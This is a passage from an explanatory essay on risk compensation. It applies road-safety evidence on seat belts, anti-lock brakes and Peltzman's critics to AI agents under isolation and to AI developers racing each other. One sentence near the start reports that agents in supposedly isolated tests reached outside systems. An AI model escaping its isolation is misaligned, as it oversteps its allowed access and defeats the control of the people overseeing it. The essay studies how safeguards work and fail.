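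The damage per failure can also grow, because people give more access to an agent they trust. Suppose the customer used to let the agent work only on a copy of its records and now lets it change the live ones. If the average failure used to take one hour to repair and now takes three, the total rises from four hours to 30. Similarly, a company that trusts its isolation may try more dangerous tasks, so an agent that gets out can do more damage. In 2026, several AI companies disclosed that agents in supposedly isolated tests had reached outside systems.

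Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, provides a simple way to measure compensation:

actual reduction in harm = (1 + f) × expected reduction

The expected reduction in harm is what engineers would predict if nobody changed their behaviour, and f measures how people respond. If f is 0, they don't compensate. If f is −0.4, they compensate partially, and an expected reduction of 50 per cent becomes 30 per cent. If f is −1, they compensate completely and the safeguard does not reduce harm. Below −1, harm increases.

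The value of f depends on whether one counts failures per run or total failures. In the agent example, the chance of failure per run falls by the full 75 per cent, so f is 0, but total failures rise by 150 per cent, so f is −3. A seller who reports the first figure and a critic who reports the second can both be right.

### Peltzman and his critics

The best-known claim of complete compensation comes from the economist Sam Peltzman. In the 1960s, the United States began to require safety features in cars, including seat belts, padded instrument panels and steering columns that absorb energy in a crash. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would be 20 per cent higher without these features. Peltzman (1975) used figures from before the rules to predict how many people would have died without them, allowing for factors such as income, alcohol, speed and the number of young drivers.

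According to Vrolix, Peltzman found that the rules had not reduced the death rate. They saved some car occupants' lives, but pedestrian deaths and accidents that damaged only property increased. He argued that drivers had rationally traded some of their new protection for faster or less careful driving.

This result depends heavily on the prediction. If the prediction was too low, the rules could have saved many lives without appearing to. In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Robertson (1977) pointed out that several other researchers had found large reductions in deaths among car occupants. In *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, Crandall and Graham (1984) repeated the analysis with data up to 1981 and more factors, such as car weight and the share of driving on rural roads. They found some compensation, but the increase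 in deaths among pedestrians and cyclists was much smaller than the number of lives saved inside cars.

*Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981) used records of 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes instead of national totals. After allowing for the type and age of vehicle, it associated the rules with about 37,000 fewer deaths between 1975 and 1978. Regulated cars also killed somewhat fewer pedestrians and cyclists, the opposite of what Peltzman had found. The owners of regulated and older cars may have differed in other ways, but this evidence makes it unlikely that riskier driving cancelled out the whole benefit of the rules.

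Seat belt laws are another test. Britain made belts compulsory for drivers in 1983, and Harvey and Durbin compared monthly casualties before and after. Vrolix reports that casualties among car drivers fell by 23 per cent, while deaths rose by 7.8 per cent among pedestrians and 13.4 per cent among cyclists. Harvey and Durbin did not rule out other causes. Evans reviewed field studies and a test-track experiment, concluded that drivers made to wear belts hardly changed how they drove, and estimated f at between −0.1 and 0.2.

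### The Munich taxis

To avoid comparing different kinds of driver, Aschenbrenner and Biehl randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with or without anti-lock brakes, as they describe in *Improved safety through improved technical measures*. These brakes release and reapply many times a second, so the wheels keep turning and the driver can still steer. The researchers collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied driving behaviour in 1985 and 1986.

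The taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents than the others, though the difference could have been due to chance. Their drivers went faster, turned more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and forced other road users to take evasive action more often. An engineering forecast had suggested that fitting the brakes to every German car would prevent 10 to 15 per cent of severe crashes.

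That looks like complete compensation, but accident counts don't measure severity. Evans noted that the crashes the brakes seemed to cause were less severe than those they prevented, and concluded that compensation was partial. Vrolix, however, reports that another year of accident records showed no difference in severity. Taxi drivers are also unusual because they drive all day, which teaches them how their car brakes, and can earn more by finishing trips sooner.

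By contrast, a study by NHTSA, the US road safety agency, found that anti-lock brakes made no significant difference to speed, following distance or lane changes. The agency lent drivers cars fitted with recording instruments, which they drove for a month with anti-lock brakes and a month without. The study used only six cars, so it could have missed small effects.

In *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*, Kahane and Dang (2009) analysed American crashes from 1995 to 2007. Anti-lock brakes reduced all crashes by 6 per cent for cars and 8 per cent for light trucks and vans, but had almost no overall effect on fatal ones. Among cars, fatal collisions with pedestrians fell by 13 per cent, while fatal crashes in which the car ran off the road rose by 9 per cent.

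Drivers taking more risks could explain the run-off-road crashes, but so could inexperience with antilock brakes. Some drivers may have taken their foot off the brake when the pedal vibrated. Others may have panicked and swerved off the road, which they couldn't have done with locked wheels. Kahane and Dang found none of these explanations convincing, and earlier NHTSA research had found little evidence that antilock brakes made drivers more aggressive. So if a safeguard works less well than expected, that doesn't prove people took more risks.

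### When compensation is partial and when it is complete

The psychologist Gerald Wilde argued that people eventually cancel out all of any safety gain by taking more risk, because they adjust their behaviour until they are back at the level of risk they accept. His supporters cite Sweden's switch from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Casualties dropped sharply while drivers felt unsafe, then returned to their old level within about a year. But Wilde did not explain how to measure the level of risk people accept, which makes his theory hard to test.

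Most of the road evidence shows partial compensation. In an experiment by Evans and Herman, a car with faster acceleration gave drivers an extra half-second of safety when crossing in front of another car. The drivers gave up 0.37 seconds of it, about three quarters, by accepting shorter gaps. Pope and Tollison, quoted by Essential Scholars (2023), found that compulsory head and neck restraints in NASCAR, an American car racing series, almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers but increased the number of accidents per race.

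Riskier behavior can cancel a safeguard's benefit or even outweigh it. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that Formula One's safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Evans also describes a five-year American study of 400 painted pedestrian crossings and 400 unpainted ones. Cars hit about twice as many pedestrians at the painted crossings, relative to the number of people crossing. The paint may have made pedestrians feel safer without making drivers more careful.

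Vrolix describes four conditions, proposed by Hedlund, that make compensation more likely: people notice the safeguard, it affects how they work or how safe they feel, they have something to gain by changing their behaviour, and they are free to change it. Racing drivers meet at least the first three. So does someone who buys an isolated agent to get more work done. The fourth also applies if the employer doesn't limit how many jobs the agent runs or what it can reach. Customers are probably most likely to compensate for the safeguards that sellers advertise as a way to go faster.

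Safeguards that people rarely notice should lose less of their benefit to riskier behaviour. Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels when a car is about to skid, even if the driver does nothing. NHTSA found that it reduced the chance of being in a fatal crash by 23 per cent for cars and 20 per cent for light trucks and vans. Those figures come from real roads, so they already include the effect of any change in how people drove.

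### Developers can compensate too

AI developers who can afford more computing face a similar choice between spending it on safety and using it to get ahead. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models competing developers who divide their computing between performance, which improves their chance of winning, and safety, which reduces the chance of a disaster that hurts them all. Cheaper computing lets them increase both, but higher performance can make a system harder to keep safe.

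Three numbers determine the result. The first two, α and β, measure how quickly safety and performance grow with the computing spent on each, and θ measures how much a gain in performance reduces safety. If a developer uses c times as much computing for both purposes, its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by

c^(α − θβ)

Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the developer's odds of avoiding a disaster are 9 to 1. It then uses four times as much computing, which doubles performance. If θ is 0.5, the odds improve to about 13 to 1, and the chance of disaster falls from 10 to 7 per cent. If θ is 2, the odds worsen to 4.5 to 1, and the chance rises to 18 per cent.

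Developers may also change how they divide their computing, so Jensen and colleagues used a computer to find each one's best response to the others. When the developers were identical, cheaper computing made them safer if θ was below α/β and more dangerous if θ was above it. The researchers checked this for many combinations of values but did not prove it. They suggest that θ could be low or even negative where customers want only safe systems, as with self-driving cars. A negative θ would be a negative alignment tax, and competition would then do less harm.

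Better safety methods are different because they need not make a system more powerful. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models safety research as building up knowledge that makes every later system less dangerous. In the model, three developers each devote 5 per cent of their computing to this research and race through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Requiring them all to devote 25 per cent makes them learn roughly 1.6 times as fast and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 53.6 per cent. A common limit on their research speed lowers it to 4.1 per cent but lengthens the period to 69 months.

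A better method that sped up learning by the same amount would presumably help about as much as the extra spending. Gan's figures are illustrative, not forecasts, but they show how a race can leave developers too little time to benefit from what they learn.

Lower risk might even start a race. Gan summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms can keep racing indefinitely if the risk of disaster is low, but not if it is high. A safety method that reduced the risk enough could therefore remove the fear that had kept both firms cautious. A firm that is behind may be more tempted to take risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were losing a simulated race were more likely to choose unsafe development.

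### When more speed is worth the same risk

A safeguard can still be useful when people compensate for it. A driver who arrives sooner at the same risk has gained time, and most people accept some risk to travel at all. Suppose that each run of the invented agent saves its user an hour and each failure wastes ten. The original 100 runs save a net 60 hours, while the 1,000 safer runs save 900. If the user bears the failures, running the agent more often makes sense, even though it fails more times in total.

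The answer changes if the failures harm strangers. Their loss rises from 40 hours to 100, while the user gains all 1,000 hours. The user could compensate them and still be far better off, but usually has no reason to, which is the problem of third-party harm again. A large average gain also doesn't justify risking a catastrophe that no one could repair.

Road studies can miss harm from extra use. Kahane and Dang compared crashes that brakes might affect with crashes that brakes could not affect, so their method would not detect harm from owners driving more miles.

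A company with many teams could run a trial like Munich's by giving an isolated agent to half of them, chosen at random. For several months it would record how many jobs each team ran, what the agent could access, how carefully people checked its work, and how much harm each failure caused, including harm to outsiders. It would also need to know who or what would otherwise have done the extra jobs, and how often those jobs would have gone wrong. The company would find the expected reduction by running a fixed set of jobs with and without isolation, then compare that with the teams' results to get f.

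Such a trial could measure common failures such as deleted files and wrong payments. It would be too small to detect a disaster that happens once in a million runs, and it could not show whether a safeguard made rival developers release more dangerous models sooner.
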